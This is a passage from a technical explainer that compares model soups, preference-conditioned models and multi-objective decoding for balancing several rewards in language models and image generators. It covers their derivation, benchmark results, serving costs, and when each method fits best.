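The hypervolumes are all small because a value of 1 would require images with top scores for both styles. The conditioned model has more than twice the soup's hypervolume, and moving its slider changes the image more smoothly.

The soup did no better than asking a language model to rewrite the prompt with more words about photographs or sketches. A developer whose rewards are easy to put into words should try rewriting prompts this way before training anything.

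The separate runs did worst, often producing one style or the other instead of a blend. Their training loss was calculated from the sum of the rewards, whereas the conditioned model calculates a loss for each reward and then weights the losses. When *ParetoSlider* trained a conditioned model on the summed rewards, that model also lost the intermediate blends. So part of the conditioned model's advantage over the separate runs comes from calculating a separate loss for each reward, which the separate runs could do too.

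Conditioning added little training time. A pass through the training data took 17.3 minutes with fixed weights, 0.7 minutes more with two adjustable rewards and 1.3 minutes more with three.

### Mixing the experts' predictions

Multi-objective decoding, which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs no training beyond the experts. After prompt x and the reply so far, y, every expert πᵢ gives a probability to each possible next token s. The system picks the token with the highest value of

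Σᵢ μᵢ log πᵢ(s | x, y)

and repeats this until the reply is complete.

The formula follows from training with a KL penalty. Averaging the log-probabilities of ideal experts gives the ideal policy for the user's preference vector (see the section on averaging). A soup only approximates this average, while mixing predictions during decoding calculates it directly. This holds only if all the experts were trained with the same KL coefficient β. Otherwise, reward i in effect gets a weight of μᵢ/βᵢ, so an expert trained with a weaker penalty gets more weight than the user asked for.

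One approximation remains, because the ideal policy assigns probabilities to whole replies, while the system chooses one token at a time. Suppose two experts with equal weights both give "Sure" and "Sorry" a probability of 0.5 as the first word. After "Sorry" they agree on everything. After "Sure" there are two possible continuations. One expert gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The exact formula gives replies that start with "Sorry" a total probability of 0.625, because it gives more weight to replies on which the experts agree. Mixing one token at a time gives them 0.5, because it doesn't account for later tokens.

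Real experts are not ideal either, but Shi and colleagues prove that the loss this causes is at most proportional to the largest error in the experts' log-probabilities. Their theorem about soups showed that merging has no comparable guarantee.

#### How much better is it?

In *Bone Soups*, decoding and merging almost tied on helpfulness and harmlessness, with hypervolumes of 1.08 and 1.06. Shi and colleagues found a clearer advantage for decoding, whose fronts were generally above the soup's for summaries and for each pair of assistant rewards. For harmlessness and humour, however, separate MORL runs did better than decoding.

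They also tested ten mixed weightings of helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. Decoding had the higher weighted score for seven of them, and the soup had the higher score for the other three, which all put at least 40% of the weight on helpfulness. With equal weights, decoding scored 0.44 and the soup 0.39, which they report as a 12.8% difference.

That percentage overstates how useful decoding is. Choosing one of the three experts at random for each prompt would score 0.41 on average, and the humour expert alone scores 0.66. For each of the ten weightings, at least one expert has a higher weighted score than both the soup and the mixed predictions. The soups on Beaver had the same problem. The results show that decoding usually scores higher than a soup when λ = μ, but not that it gives users the best available model.

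In another test, Shi and colleagues used three experts whose training they had stopped early. Decoding scored an average of 59.5 over five qualities, compared with 57.8 for the soup and 59.0 for the best single expert. Decoding seems to work better than the soup when the experts are imperfect, though the test covered only 200 prompts.

#### What it costs

Mixing the predictions of N experts takes N passes through the network for every token. If the experts are adapters, their weights take little extra memory, but each expert also needs its own stored record of the conversation. For LLaMA-2-7B at 16-bit precision, that record takes about 0.5 MB per token, so a 2,000-token conversation takes about 1 GB per expert.

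A server can process the N passes as one batch, so a single user might not notice much delay. But with three experts, a busy server could handle only about a third as many users.

Mixing predictions during decoding can combine models with different sizes and starting weights, which merging cannot do. The models must still share a tokeniser, which splits text into tokens. Shi and colleagues combined a seven-billion-weight coding model with two 13-billion-weight models, one trained for safety and one for general quality. When the coding model had 75% of the weight in the mixture, the mixture solved 45% of the coding problems and 44% of the mathematics problems, compared with 42% and 33% for the coding model alone.

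### Which method to use

In nearly all these comparisons, researchers test their own method against a default soup, with λ = μ and single-reward experts. They rarely include the simple improvements from earlier sections, such as choosing λ by search or adding one jointly trained model to the soup. The gaps in hypervolume are often too large for a better λ to explain, but the gaps in utility are probably larger than what a developer would gain over a soup with those improvements.

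Soups have their clearest advantage when a new reward is added, since a preference-conditioned model normally needs retraining. In a partial exception, Lee and colleagues found that a model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness covered most of the front for humour and helpfulness when they changed only the prompt. This may have been an easy case, because their humour reward favours short, casual replies and a model trained for harmlessness has already learned to give short refusals. A reward for quite different behaviour would be a better test.

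Gupta and colleagues argue that soups are hard to serve efficiently because the server has to merge weights for every request. Keeping the adapters separate avoids the merging but adds some computation per token. A preference-conditioned model avoids both because users with different preferences share the same weights, and it adds only a few dozen tokens to the prompt.

However, putting the preference in the prompt gives the provider less control. A user could try to override it by typing a different percentage, but a message can't change a soup's coefficients. Replies may also follow the setting less consistently. Xie and colleagues found that, under a fixed preference, the soup's scores varied least when there were three rewards, although their own method's scores varied less than the soup's when there were two.

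| Situation | Method it favours | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Two or three rewards, known in advance | Preference-conditioned model | Higher hypervolume than plain soups in the tests of Lee and colleagues and Xie and colleagues, and about half the training for two rewards |
| Many rewards | Soup, tentatively | Shen and colleagues merged 21 experts, while the tests of conditioned models above stop at three rewards |
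| Rewards added later | Soup | One new expert is enough; changing only a conditioned model's prompt has worked for one related reward |
| Data that teams cannot pool | Soup if the experts share a starting model, otherwise mixed predictions | Both need only finished experts; Shi and colleagues combined models of different sizes |
| Data that teams cannot pool, but reward models they can share | Preference-conditioned model | Gupta and colleagues need only reward models, which teams can train on separate data |
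| Small serving budget | Preference-conditioned model, or a few merged presets | Each takes one pass per token, while mixed predictions take N |
| Good compromises in the middle of the front | Preference-conditioned model | It trains on those preferences directly; *ParetoSlider* and Lee and colleagues report better compromises than soups |
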